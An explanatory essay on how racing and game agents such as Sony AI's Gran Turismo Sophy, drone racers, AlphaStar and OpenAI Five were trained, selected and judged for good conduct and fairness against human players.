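The experiment somewhat favours the mixture. The test opponents were copies of the October Sophy, and the winning mixture already contained well-behaved trained agents, so the test opponents were fairly similar to some of those used in training. The results show that training opponents affect an agent's conduct, but they are weaker evidence of which group best prepares an agent to race against people.

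Some evidence from racing against people comes from July 2021, when Sophy braked and let Tomoaki Yamanaka past. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces this partly to flaws in Sophy's inputs and training scenarios, and partly to its training opponents, which could not catch up once they fell behind. Sophy therefore had little practice at being passed. Before the October rematch, the team trained successively better opponents and made sure they behaved well. In the rematch, a Sophy car passed Yamanaka in almost the same place and held its ground when the two came nearly wheel to wheel. The team had also changed the network, the inputs and the training scenarios by then, so better opponents can explain only part of the improvement.

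### What the agent could not see

An agent can only be considerate towards cars it perceives properly. Sony AI's first two ways of representing nearby cars, the imaginary rays and the grid, could both hide a rival. The grid also made the agent's predictions jump when a car crossed from one cell to the next.

More training data might have smoothed out those jumps, but the agent's data came from the opponents it raced. Sony AI worried that the jumps could return during the event if people drove differently from those opponents. A defect in how the agent perceived cars could go unnoticed until the agent raced an unfamiliar driver.

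The sorted lists of cars ahead and behind largely solved both problems, but they reduced each car to a point with a position, velocity and acceleration, so Sophy could not directly see which way a rival's car was pointing. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* compares a Sophy-type agent with one that uses a forward-facing camera. The camera agent won by larger margins on the narrow, walled Tokyo Expressway, which the researchers attribute to its better sense of rivals' orientation and the gaps between them. At Sarthe, the Sophy-type agent spent less time touching other cars because its precise information helped it avoid collisions at the first corner.

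Some of Sophy's apparent politeness in July was a perceptual mistake. One of its inputs indicated only that a car was somewhere within 75 metres ahead. Sophy had seldom trained with a rival 30 to 75 metres in front, and it relied on this crude signal instead of the rival's exact distance and speed. As a result, it slowed behind cars too far away to be a danger. The engineers removed the signal and added practice at catching distant cars.

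### Rehearsing rare situations

Even good opponents may not give an agent enough practice in important situations. To make a slingshot pass, for example, the agent must follow a rival closely on a long straight, gain speed from the reduced air resistance, and then pull out to get by. The chance may come a few times in a race or never. If the rival always drives on the right, the agent will learn to pass only on the left, and a person can stop it by driving on the left. Wurman and colleagues call this the exposure problem, because an agent can't reach some situations unless its opponents cooperate.

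Sony AI asked a retired competitive Gran Turismo driver to identify a few situations on each track that were likely to decide a race. The engineers then built practice scenarios around them, varying the cars' positions, speeds and spacing:

| Scenario | What the agent practised |
|---|---|
| Full track with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 7 opponents nearby | Driving alone and in traffic |
| Race starts | Getting away from each position on the grid in a crowd |
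| Difficult corners and chicanes | Passing and defending among several cars |
| Slipstream passes at Sarthe | Overtaking on either side of a rival on a straight |

For some of the slipstream scenarios, the engineers used very simple controllers as opponents. Each kept steering its car back towards a fixed path, such as one along the left side of the track. They raced poorly, but they guaranteed that Sophy would meet a car where the engineers wanted one.

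Sophy practised all the scenarios throughout its training because it could lose skills it stopped using. The engineers stored the experience from different scenarios in separate tables and drew a fixed share from each whenever they updated the policy. In a test against a slightly weaker Sophy, removing the slipstream scenarios lowered the team score from 19.73 to 18.57. Removing them and storing all the experience in one table lowered it to 16.73.

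Those scores measure competitiveness, but the practice probably helped Sophy's manners too, because an agent that can pass cleanly has less to gain by shoving.

### Opponents are part of the specification

The mathematics of training makes the role of opponents explicit. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who trained agents to race small drones, write the quantity that an agent maximises as an average over its own policy and the policies of the others. In simplified form,

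J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with opponents drawn from a population D.

Here π is the agent's policy, and E is the average over many races. Changing D changes which policy scores best, even if every term and weight in the reward function stays the same. A developer who publishes only the reward function has therefore not fully specified the agent's conduct.

Geles and colleagues trained four drones together, each with its own policy, and the drones learned to avoid one another almost perfectly by settling on complementary routes. When the researchers raced each policy against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average, because each policy had learned to fly with three particular partners.

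A trained policy can also behave differently depending on who is present. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) reports another drone experiment, in which an agent reached 9.9 metres per second against an active rival but only 8.7 once the rival had crashed. A test of manners therefore needs to include the kinds of opponents the agent will face.

### Choosing opponents automatically

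Sony AI chose Sophy's opponents by hand because the results depended so heavily on them. In 2022, it suggested that more of this choice might become possible to automate. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) lists automated reward design among its current research frontiers, but not automated opponent selection.

Other researchers have automated it, usually by selecting opponents for their strength. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) gives saved agents Elo ratings, which are calculated from results as in chess, and draws opponents from the top of the ranking. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) favours opponents that the learner beats about half the time. If p is the learner's win rate against an opponent, that opponent's weight is

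p × (1 − p).

An opponent that the learner beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats nine times in ten has a weight of 0.09. The method also spreads 10% of the choices evenly, so that the learner still meets the others.

This weighting makes practice efficient but doesn't account for manners. In a racing game, an agent that won half its races against the learner by ramming would receive the highest possible weight. Sony AI's experiment suggests that a learner trained against a population full of such agents would learn to stay out of everyone's way.

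Geles and colleagues automated part of the choice of opponents and aimed for variety as well as strength. Three-quarters of the time, their learner raced earlier versions of itself, mostly recent ones. Otherwise it raced agents from a fixed pool of 20, including four that had trained alone and ignored other drones. In simulated races with different numbers of drones, the resulting policy crashed 23% of the time, compared with 78% for policies that had trained alone. Training against earlier versions was enough for four-drone races, but the varied pool helped in larger ones.

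These reckless opponents seem to have helped the drones, although Sony AI's aggressive agents made its learners timid. The proportion of reckless opponents may explain the difference. If the researchers drew evenly from the pool, only about one opponent in twenty was reckless, which is enough to teach caution without making every encounter look dangerous. People still had to choose which opponents to include in the pool.

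Cornelisse and colleagues kept self-play but penalised the policy for straying too far from the behaviour of a small model they had trained to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving. The rate of at-fault collisions with recorded drivers fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, but the policy left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%. The method avoids having to find opponents who drive like people, but the researchers tested it on ordinary roads, where drivers are not racing each other.

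## Who decided whether the agent behaved well enough?

Sony AI's training runs produced thousands of saved policies, some faster and some cleaner than others. Automatic measurements such as collision counts narrowed the candidates, and then people chose which would race.

### Why training did not settle the choice

Wurman and colleagues explain why they could not rely on the simpler approach of training the agent until it stopped improving and then racing the last version. After Sophy's performance levelled off, further training still changed its individual skills. One saved policy might be slightly better than the previous one at a slipstream pass but slightly worse at a chicane.

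The training method kept changing how Sophy drove. The agent kept trying random variations on its actions, and each update used a random sample of its stored driving data, in which new data steadily replaced old. In a test of one slipstream pass, the agent's success rate kept rising and falling late in training, even with the best setup.

The policies' manners presumably varied too, because braking a moment later can turn close following into a bump. The total reward could not show which policy behaved best either, because a policy can offset collision penalties by driving faster.

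### How Sony AI chose the October policies

For the October 2021 rematch, Sony AI first ran every saved policy through a single race against other AI agents and recorded its lap times, its time off the course and its collisions. It kept the policies on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other policy matched or beat on every measure. Some made-up figures show how such a filter works:

| Policy | Lap time | Times off course | Collisions | Result |
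|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 193.4 s | 2 | 6 | Kept, because it is the fastest |
| B | 194.0 s | 1 | 2 | Kept, because A is dirtier and D is slower |
| C | 194.3 s | 1 | 3 | Dropped, because B is faster and hits fewer cars |
| D | 195.5 s | 0 | 0 | Kept, because it is the cleanest |

The filter removes policies that are clearly worse than another, but it doesn't determine how bad a collision is. Policy A passes the filter despite its six collisions, so somebody still has to decide whether six is too many.

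The remaining policies went through a series of set tests, which the engineers called an "n-athlon", measuring lap speed and tactical skills such as starting a race and using the slipstream. After the July event, Sony AI added two kinds of test for excessive caution. One checked whether a policy lost speed when a rival was far ahead, and the other recreated the moment when Sophy had braked and let Tomoaki Yamanaka past. These tests were useful alongside the collision counts, because a policy that gives way to everyone will hit very few cars.

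The engineers put all the scores into one ranked spreadsheet. A committee studied it along with plots and videos, and picked a small set of policies that seemed the most competitive and the best behaved.

Those policies then all raced each other in a round-robin tournament. With n policies this takes n(n − 1)/2 pairings, so eight finalists would need 28. A round robin of thousands of policies would be impractical, particularly because Gran Turismo Sport ran only in real time and a seven-lap race at Sarthe lasted more than 22 minutes.

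The committee looked at team scores and collision figures from the tournament. Team scores alone would have been a poor measure of sportsmanship because the eight cars share a fixed number of points, so a team gains when a rival spins, even if one of its own cars caused the spin. The committee chose the policies that seemed most likely to beat the human drivers while incurring few penalties.

Finally, the candidate policies drove short races against test drivers at Polyphony Digital, and the drivers' subjective reports counted towards the decision. This was the only step in which people raced against the policies.

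Running the automatic filter first kept the work manageable, but it meant that people judged only the policies that passed. The test drivers might have very much liked a policy that raced closely and often brushed other cars harmlessly, but they would never have seen it if the filter had rejected it for its collision count.

### A separate policy for the start at Sarthe

The organisers used a standing start at Sarthe because the final chicane is so close to the starting line. A policy that drove well over a whole lap could drive badly in the crowd after the start, so Sophy used a separate starter policy for the first 2,100 metres.

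Switching between policies had gone badly in July. Each Sophy car then had one policy for driving alone and another for traffic, and one car switched between them mid-turn. The traffic policy would have taken a more conservative line, so it could not handle the car's speed and position, and the car spun. Sony AI replaced the pair with a single, deeper network before October. The new switch at Sarthe came at a set distance, so the engineers could at least rehearse it.

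The Sophy car that crashed in the first chicane despite the starter policy dropped to last place but recovered to win. In a friendly rematch immediately afterwards, the Sophy cars used the starter policy for the whole race, and Wurman and colleagues report similar results. One race is weak evidence, but the more competitive policy may have given little advantage.

### The results and penalties in 2021

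The same four human drivers raced four Sophy cars at both events. First place earned 10 points, followed by 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the organisers doubled the points at Sarthe. Gran Turismo's timeline of the project gives the totals as 86 to 70 for the human team on 2 July and 104 to 52 for Sophy on 21 October. The finishing positions show where the points came from:

| Races | July: humans | July: Sophy | October: humans | October: Sophy |
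|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore together | 38 | 40 | 24 | 54 |
| Sarthe, at double points | 48 | 30 | 28 | 50 |
| Total | 86 | 70 | 52 | 104 |

In July, Sophy was two points ahead before the last race. It then lost heavily at Sarthe, where the human drivers finished first, second, fifth and seventh. In October, it took the top two places in all three races.

For the July event as a whole, Sony AI reports two collision infractions and one warning for the agents, and one collision infraction for the human drivers.

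Of the three October races, Wurman and colleagues give figures for Sarthe, which had the most incidents. Sophy received two penalties there for excessive contact, and the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. Both teams also received several smaller penalties for leaving the course, mainly in the final chicane.

These figures show that Sophy's driving stayed within what stewards will penalize without disqualifying anyone. That was an improvement on the agents that Polyphony's drivers had rejected shortly before the July event. The figures can't establish a trend, because the July count covers three races and the October count covers one. They are also too small to rank the two teams on manners, since one different decision by the stewards would have changed the comparison.

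### Contact time and the human champion

Stewards and test drivers cannot watch every race that a research team runs, so researchers often use contact time as a proxy. Contact time is the number of seconds a car spends touching any other car during a race, and a computer can calculate it for any number of races.

In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, researchers used contact time to choose which versions of their camera-based agent to compare with people. They trained the agent from three random starting points. In each test race, it started last and had four laps to pass 19 cars driven by the built-in AI.

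The researchers considered only policies with a better contact time than the worst they had recorded for a human champion, Mikail Hizal, who had won Gran Turismo World Series events in 2019 and 2020. Hizal drove three trials on each track and restarted any in which he lost control and spun. The researchers chose the qualifying policy from each training run with the largest winning margin, which is the distance in metres between the agent and its best-placed rival when the agent finished. They evaluated each chosen policy over 500 races.

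The plots of contact time per race extend to about 8 seconds on the Tokyo Expressway, 6 seconds at Spa and 10 seconds at Sarthe, so even a strong driver or agent could spend several seconds of a race touching other cars.

A limit taken from a champion's worst race is generous. Suppose the champion's contact times in three races are 1, 2 and 6 seconds, which average 3. An agent that averages 5.5 seconds passes, although it touches other cars for nearly twice as long as the champion does on average. The limit also depends on how many races the champion drives, because extra races can raise the worst result but never lower it.

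Something like this happened at Sarthe, where the chosen agent passed the test but still had more contact overall than the champion. The researchers blame randomness in the game, since cars' positions can diverge widely after the first corner, where most collisions occur. The generous limit probably contributed, and luck may have too, because a policy that passes by having a few unusually clean races is likely to do worse when it races again.

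The selection rule also gave no credit for reducing contact below the limit. With a limit of 6 seconds, it would rank a policy with 5.9 seconds of contact and a winning margin of 500 metres above one with no contact and a margin of 490 metres, although almost any steward would choose the second.

### What contact time leaves out

Contact time is the same for both cars in a collision, whoever caused it. Suppose car A runs into the back of car B and they touch for 0.2 seconds. Both cars record 0.2 seconds, even if B spins and A drives on to win. The duration is also a poor guide to the harm, as these invented incidents show:

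| Incident | Contact time for A | Contact time for B | A steward's likely view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taps B from behind, and B spins | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | A is to blame |
| B brakes for no reason, and A runs into it | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | B is to blame |
| A and B rub doors on a straight, and neither loses time | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | No penalty |
| A forces B off the track without touching it | 0 s | 0 s | A is to blame |

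By this measure, the harmless rub is ten times as bad as the tap that causes a spin, and the fourth incident is clean.

These errors matter less when researchers compare agents under the same conditions. If the built-in cars bump into every agent about equally often, the bumps raise all the scores by a similar amount and don't change the ranking. But an agent that pushes through traffic gives other cars more chances to hit it than one that hangs back. Contact time therefore makes timid agents look better behaved than they are, which is a good reason to combine it with a measure of success such as the winning margin.

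Muslimani and colleagues used a different proxy for agents in the same game. They counted a collision against a car only if the car was moving towards an opponent faster than a set speed when the collision was detected. In a rear-end collision, the follower is moving towards the leader while the leader is moving away, so the collision should count only against the follower. Light contact would not count. However, the collision still counts against the follower when the leader brakes for no reason, and a slow, deliberate shove is not counted.

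Ranking agents by results raises a similar problem, because the best agent depends on how the results are scored. The drones that Geles and colleagues trained alone crashed often but won more often than those trained against varied opponents. They may be the better choice if only first place counts, but any scoring that rewards consistent finishes favours the others.

### Human judges or proxy measures?

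The strongest argument for proxies is that no panel of experts could keep up with the amount of driving that automated tests produce. If a lap of Sarthe takes about three and a quarter minutes, as it did for Sophy in 2021, then 500 four-lap races amount to more than 100 hours of driving. A computer can measure all of it, with many consoles running at once. According to Sony AI, automated tests ran on more than 1,000 PlayStations in parallel when Sophy became a commercial product.

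Proxies are also more consistent than human judges, in that the same recording always produces the same number. Ma and colleagues, who also tried an AI model as a judge, asked ten people familiar with Gran Turismo 7 which agent in each pair better fitted the instruction to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The people agreed with one another 78.54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. Their answers combined speed and manners, so the figure doesn't show how well people agree about manners alone.

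A simple model suggests how much a committee might help. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each judge finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two judges then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If two judges are each right with probability p, independently of each other, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.7854 gives p ≈ 0.88. A majority of three such judges would be right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 96% of the time. More judges help only if the disagreements are honest mistakes. If one judge tolerates more contact than another, a vote can decide which policy to use but can't show that the policy is right.

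People have a clear advantage when context matters. A test driver can report that an agent left no room in a corner even though the cars never touched, and a steward can consider what each driver could see. Ma and colleagues note that developers typically rely on expert human judges for agents meant for a finished game. For their own research they used proxies, but soon found that contact time was not enough because some agents took illegal shortcuts, so they added a limit on time spent off the course.

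The researchers set both limits by training five Sophy agents and taking the worst figure among them. Any agent that exceeded either limit went to last place. As they acknowledge, setting the limits this way favours Sophy, since all five Sophy agents pass by definition. An agent now has to be at least as clean as the worst of five existing agents, whereas under the earlier limit it had to be at least as clean as a champion on a bad day. If developers kept setting limits this way, each generation could be a little rougher than the last and still pass.

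They also ran a hundred races per agent and kept only the middle half by performance. This reduces the effect of luck but is a questionable way to assess manners. A driver who behaves well in nine races and wrecks someone in the tenth has a serious problem, and this method may discard the tenth race.

Proxies are easiest to exploit when training rewards the agent for improving them. The camera-based agent lost 6 points for each step in which it touched another car. At ten steps a second, it would lose 60 points for a full second of contact, about as much as it earned for 60 metres of progress. Because training already pushed contact time down, a low contact time at the end was weak evidence of good manners in general. The agent could have learned to drive more cleanly, or to intimidate rivals without touching them.

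Sophy could not learn to please its test drivers in the same way, because its reward function never included their opinions. The engineers could still learn what pleased the drivers, and at Sarthe they tried many reward functions until the drivers accepted the result. Enough rounds of this would also favour policies whose faults the drivers happened to overlook, but this would take far longer because each new policy needed at least a week of training before anyone could race against it.

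## What makes a contest between a person and a learned agent fair?

Penalty terms, stewards and test drivers all deal with an agent's conduct. Fairness also depends on what each side can see, how fast it can react and which controls it has. The organisers set these conditions before the start. A driver who rams other drivers is behaving badly, but may be racing under the same conditions as everyone else.

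An agent wins fairly if it does so through something its opponent would accept as part of the game. The result doesn't have to be even, since strong players beat weak ones fairly all the time. Difficulty settings make a race closer, which is a separate matter from making it fair.

There is no agreed test for this. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for real-time matches between people and computers. Wurman and colleagues thought that a race against Sophy could never be entirely fair. They aimed to make it "fair enough", using methods that would still work if Sophy became part of the game, and they published a comparison of the two sides:

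| Condition | Sophy in 2021 | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Exact coordinates for about the next six seconds of road | A less precise view, but one that included kerbs and surfaces beyond the track's edges |
| Rivals | Exact position, velocity and acceleration, with each car as a single point | Whole cars, judged by eye |
| View behind | As clear as the view ahead | Mirrors, or a control for looking back |
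| Own car | Exact load and slip angle for each tyre | Less precise information |
| Controls | Steering, throttle and brake | The same, plus gears, traction control and brake balance |
| Rate of control | 10 decisions a second | Steering and pedals that respond 60 times a second |
| Reaction | 23–30 milliseconds (ms) of communication and processing | 200–250 ms, a figure often quoted for professional athletes |

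### What the agent can see

Sophy's clearest unfair advantage is that it can see behind its car while still watching the road ahead, whereas a human driver has to look away from the road to check a mirror. Wurman and colleagues point out that Sophy never practised against opponents with blind spots, so it did not learn to exploit blind spots deliberately. It could still defend against a passing move that a human driver would have noticed too late.

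The human drivers' better view of kerbs was probably a much smaller advantage. Sophy could sense kerbs only by driving on them, but it had plenty of chances to do so in more than 45,000 hours of driving during training.

Sony AI later built an agent without most of Sophy's extra information. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* describes a policy that receives a forward view of 64 × 64 pixels, or about one pixel for every 500 on a player's screen. The researchers turned off the display that shows speed and a track map, and covered the rear-view mirror. The policy receives no coordinates for the track or for other cars. It still receives exact figures for its own velocity, acceleration and rotation, along with its recent steering and pedal inputs.

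This agent sees less behind it than a person does, so it has to remember where other cars were. Its network is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one moment to the next. When the researchers removed this memory, the agent could not overtake anyone.

The agent had more help in training than in the race. A second network, called the critic, estimated future rewards from exact data about the track and nearby cars, and the policy learned from those estimates. When the researchers limited the critic to what the policy could see, the agent failed to finish first in most test races. The critic's help seems fair because the critic plays no part in the race, and a human driver may also study a map of the circuit beforehand.

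The camera agent, the champion Mikail Hizal and another expert player each raced the built-in AI rather than each other. In Tokyo, the agent had the largest winning margins of anyone tested. At Spa, it matched a Sophy-type agent and did better than both people. At Sarthe, its results were better than the other expert's and most of Hizal's. An agent without mirrors might do worse against a human who attacks from behind, and the researchers leave races against top drivers to future work.

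Giving an agent a fairer view of the race can also make its conduct worse. The camera agent, which lacked Sophy's exact information, made more contact with other cars at Sarthe, so a studio that wants clean racing has a reason to let its agent keep some of the information advantage.

### How fast the agent reacts

Sophy's reaction time was usually longer than 23 to 30 ms, because the agent observed the game only ten times a second and a sudden event could wait up to 100 ms before the agent received any sign of it. Adding the two delays gives a reaction time of 23 to 130 ms, averaging about 77. At 180 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres in 77 ms and 10 to 12.5 metres in the 200 to 250 ms that a professional athlete might need to react.

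To find out how much this mattered, Wurman and colleagues retrained the agent with artificial delays of 100, 200 and 250 ms. All three versions still achieved superhuman lap times at Maggiore, so Sophy's speed around a track does not depend on fast reflexes. The experiment is weaker evidence about racing, because the cars drove alone. Fast reactions matter most when a rival brakes without warning, whereas a track is predictable and an agent trained with a delay can learn to start each action earlier.

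OpenAI had dealt with the same problem in Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. Each human player controls one character, called a hero, but OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, controlled all five heroes on a team. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) gave the agent's average reaction time as 80 ms and acknowledged that this was faster than a human's.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman calculated an average reaction time of 82.5 ms for OpenAI Five, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). The game ran at 30 frames a second, and the agent observed every fourth frame, so new information waited between zero and three frames, or 1.5 on average. The agent could respond one frame later, which brought the total to 2.5 frames of 33 ms each.

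OpenAI raised the agent's reaction time to 200 ms before a match that August against a team that included former professionals. It saw no evidence that this changed how the agent played, and it attributed the agent's strength more to teamwork than to reflexes.

The final version of the Dota 2 agent, which beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, took 217 ms on average to react. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the game no longer waited for the network to choose an action, but ran for another four frames while the network computed. The agent therefore responded five to eight frames after an event, or 167 to 267 ms. This saved computing power and made the agent's reactions more human.

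Berner and colleagues compare OpenAI Five's reaction time with a human reaction time of about 250 ms in controlled experiments, and say that people probably take longer during a Dota game. One reason is that they first have to notice the event. OpenAI Five received everything visible to its team at once, including the health and position of every hero, whereas a person has to click around the map to check. If an enemy attacks a hero while the player is looking elsewhere, the player may take several seconds to respond. Matching an agent's reaction time to a person's therefore doesn't make their reactions equal unless their views of the game are also similar.

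### How often and how precisely it acts

Sophy acted less often than the human drivers, but this was not much of a handicap. Wurman and colleagues tested rates from 5 to 60 decisions a second and found no substantial gain above 10. People can't make 60 separate decisions a second, although they can turn a wheel or press a pedal more smoothly than Sophy did.

To keep steering within human ability, Vasco and colleagues also limited their agent to changing the steering angle by at most 3 degrees per decision, or 30 degrees a second. Driving alone, the agent still beat the best time among more than 130,000 human players on each of three tracks. It did so on 94% of its laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and all of them at Spa.

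Action rates caused much more trouble in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and command armies of many separate units. Players often measure speed in actions per minute. A fast player can beat a larger army by pulling damaged units out of a fight one at a time while keeping the rest firing.

In December 2018 DeepMind's agent AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, though TLO was not playing his usual StarCraft faction. Critics called the matches unfair because the agent had superhuman speed and precision, Scientific American reported. AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from both players until their units get close. A person has to move the camera to see more than one screenful.

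DeepMind had limited the agent's action rate for these games to 600 actions a minute over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a full minute. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) found that in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270, and its highest five-second rate was 495 to MaNa's 615.

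MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he switched rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar was fastest in the battle that probably decided the game, when it was moving individual units, choosing targets and disabling enemy units.

### Do equal averages make a fair match?

Suppose a person and an agent each make 1,800 actions in a ten-minute game, an average of 180 a minute. The person works steadily, at 15 actions every five seconds. The agent makes 50 actions in the five seconds that decide the main battle and skips 35 unimportant ones at other times. It has the same average as the person but acts more than three times as fast during those five seconds. Even if it skipped nothing, the burst would raise its average only to 183.5.

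The difference in accuracy widens the gap. If a third of the person's actions in the battle are repeated or misplaced clicks, the person makes 10 useful actions to the agent's 50. Equal average rates are therefore poor evidence of a fair contest. A better comparison would count only useful actions over a few seconds of combat.

Korzekwa tried to compare AlphaStar's peak action rates in combat with those of professional players. In games between professionals, five-second peaks were usually between 200 and 350 actions a minute. He could not confidently identify any above 400 to 450 after allowing for repeated clicks and orders unrelated to the fighting. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar had a combat peak of almost 500 or more, with perfect accuracy. One professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215, so a much lower limit would still have let the agent play at a professional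 level.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but he thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed. He had to judge by eye which human actions belonged to a battle, and he sampled only some of the peaks.

Some players rejected the whole complaint. A former semi-professional, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, argued that skill at StarCraft is largely the ability to work out the right actions very quickly, so an agent that does this faster is simply better at the game. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to slow down an agent's decisions, but it doesn't address how fast the agent can carry them out. A person who knows which 50 actions to take still cannot perform them in five seconds with a mouse. As Vinyals and colleagues point out, StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind, and removing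 those limits changes the game.

### How DeepMind changed AlphaStar's limits

DeepMind first addressed AlphaStar's view of the game by training a version that had to move a camera, as human players do. That version played MaNa live in January 2019 and lost. The camera may have caused the loss, but this version had also trained for only half as long as the earlier one, and MaNa found an obvious weakness in how it managed its units.

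For its online games later that year, DeepMind tightened the conditions in consultation with professional players and with Blizzard, the game's publisher:

| Condition | December 2018 games | Online games in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | The whole map, apart from areas hidden from both players | Full detail only inside a camera view, which the agent had to spend actions to move |
| Action limit | 600 a minute over 5 seconds, falling to 300 over a full minute | 22 non-duplicate actions in any 5 seconds |
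| Races and maps | One race on one map | All three races on four maps |

The new limit works out at 264 actions a minute, but the two limits use different units. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), one agent action could include selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. The agent could therefore still, in principle, reach 792 actions a minute on the game's own counter without repeating an order. The limit itself also allowed the agent to use all 22 actions in the first second or two and then wait.

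AlphaStar's averages on that counter were far lower, at 200 to 259 actions a minute depending on its race. People averaged 234 to 317. AlphaStar's highest recorded rates were 621 with Protoss, 755 with Terran and 1,192 with Zerg, compared with human maximums of 1,814, 890 and 4,199. The Zerg peak exceeded 792 perhaps because the limit did not count duplicate actions. Human peaks on this counter mean little, since players can repeat an order many times by holding down a key. Vinyals and colleagues therefore also compared "effective" actions, which the game counts separately, and report that AlphaStar's peaks were substantially lower than people's. This comparison is much better evidence than the averages from the first matches, although it doesn't show how accurately each side clicked.

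AlphaStar's reaction time was also longer than its computing time. It took about 110 ms to turn an observation into an action, but it also decided in advance when to look at the game again, and it waited 370 ms on average. An unexpected event at a random point in a 370 ms wait would go unseen for about 185 ms on average, so the total reaction time would be roughly 295 ms. The true average was probably longer, because unexpected events are more likely to fall within long waits than short ones, and some waits lasted seconds.

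Under these conditions, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated players on the European server. This doesn't show that it would have beaten MaNa in 2018 under the same limits, because DeepMind had also changed its training. In a simplified setup, Vinyals and colleagues found that lowering the action limit made the agent significantly weaker, and that raising it also made the agent weaker. They suggest that an agent allowed more actions concentrates on perfecting small manoeuvres and learns fewer strategies.

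TLO said the new version felt "very fair" and its control no longer seemed superhuman. He had helped choose the limits and co-wrote the paper, so his approval carries less weight than an outsider's would. MaNa, who had lost to the earlier version, said the limits made for "compelling games".

### Which controls each side has

Differences in controls can favour either side. Sophy could not change gear or adjust its traction control, which expert drivers often use to make a clean standing start. AlphaStar could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, whereas people have to assign units to groups in advance. Vinyals and colleagues say the agent did not seem to exploit this advantage, because it had first learned to play by imitating people.

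Applying the same restrictions to both sides doesn't always make a contest fair. In OpenAI Five's Dota 2 matches, the restrictions suited the agent. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, so its human opponents had to choose from those 17 too. The agent had trained only with those heroes, while a professional may have spent years mastering other heroes and the tactics that depend on them. OpenAI also excluded items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have made the agent more complicated.

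### Whether the person knows it is a machine

AlphaStar's online opponents did not know when they were playing it. In a July 2019 notice, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, Blizzard told players that the agent would play anonymously in blind trials, and that they could opt in to possible matches against it and change their choice at any time. According to Vinyals and colleagues, most players opted in, and AlphaStar was not given its opponents' identities either.

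AlphaStar's identity was hard to keep secret. Players tried to work out whether they had played against it and posted recordings of suspicious games. DeepMind ended one round of testing early because AlphaStar had lost its anonymity after 50 games, and it spread the final round over several accounts.

DeepMind kept AlphaStar anonymous so that people would play as they normally would. If they had recognised it, they could have tried strategies designed to confuse a machine, as MaNa did once he had found its weakness. But anonymity also protected the agent, because people couldn't study it the way competitive players study their regular opponents. Vinyals and colleagues accept that their results do not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

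For four days in April 2019, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five openly to find out whether creative opponents could beat it consistently. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it at least once. Berner and colleagues counted abandoned games as wins for the agent, and these made up 3,140 of its 7,215 victories. Without them, it still won about 99% of the remaining games.

AlphaStar's opponents had some say because they opted in, but they agreed only that they might face a machine. Such limited consent seems reasonable for a short experiment that needed blind trials. It would be harder to justify in a finished game, where a studio would learn little scientifically by hiding its agents. Gran Turismo 7 avoids the problem in custom races because players choose Sophy from a menu of opponents.

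Knowing that an opponent is an agent also helps people race well. A driver who knows that the car ahead is Sophy can assume that it has exact information about cars close behind, even where a human would have a blind spot. If the opponent is unidentified, the driver has to guess, before trying to pass, whether the car ahead has noticed them.

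## What changed when Sophy had to race ordinary players?

After the 2021 events, Sophy raced top drivers in one more exhibition, in Salzburg in July 2022, according to Gran Turismo. Seven months later it was added to Gran Turismo 7, where it could race players who did not know they should leave a rival room in a corner.

### Four releases

Sony released four versions between February 2023 and December 2025, all for the PlayStation 5 only:

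| Release | Where players found it | Range | How Sony described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Race Together, a temporary mode | 4 cars, 4 tracks | For "players of all levels" |
| 2.0, November 2023 | Quick Race, permanently | 340 cars, 9 tracks | "Fun and exciting" |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Custom Race | More than 500 cars, 19 tracks | More "sportsmanship, finesse, and temperament" |
| 3.0, December 2025 | The Power Pack, a $29.99 add-on | 50 new races | The most authentic AI racing behaviour so far |

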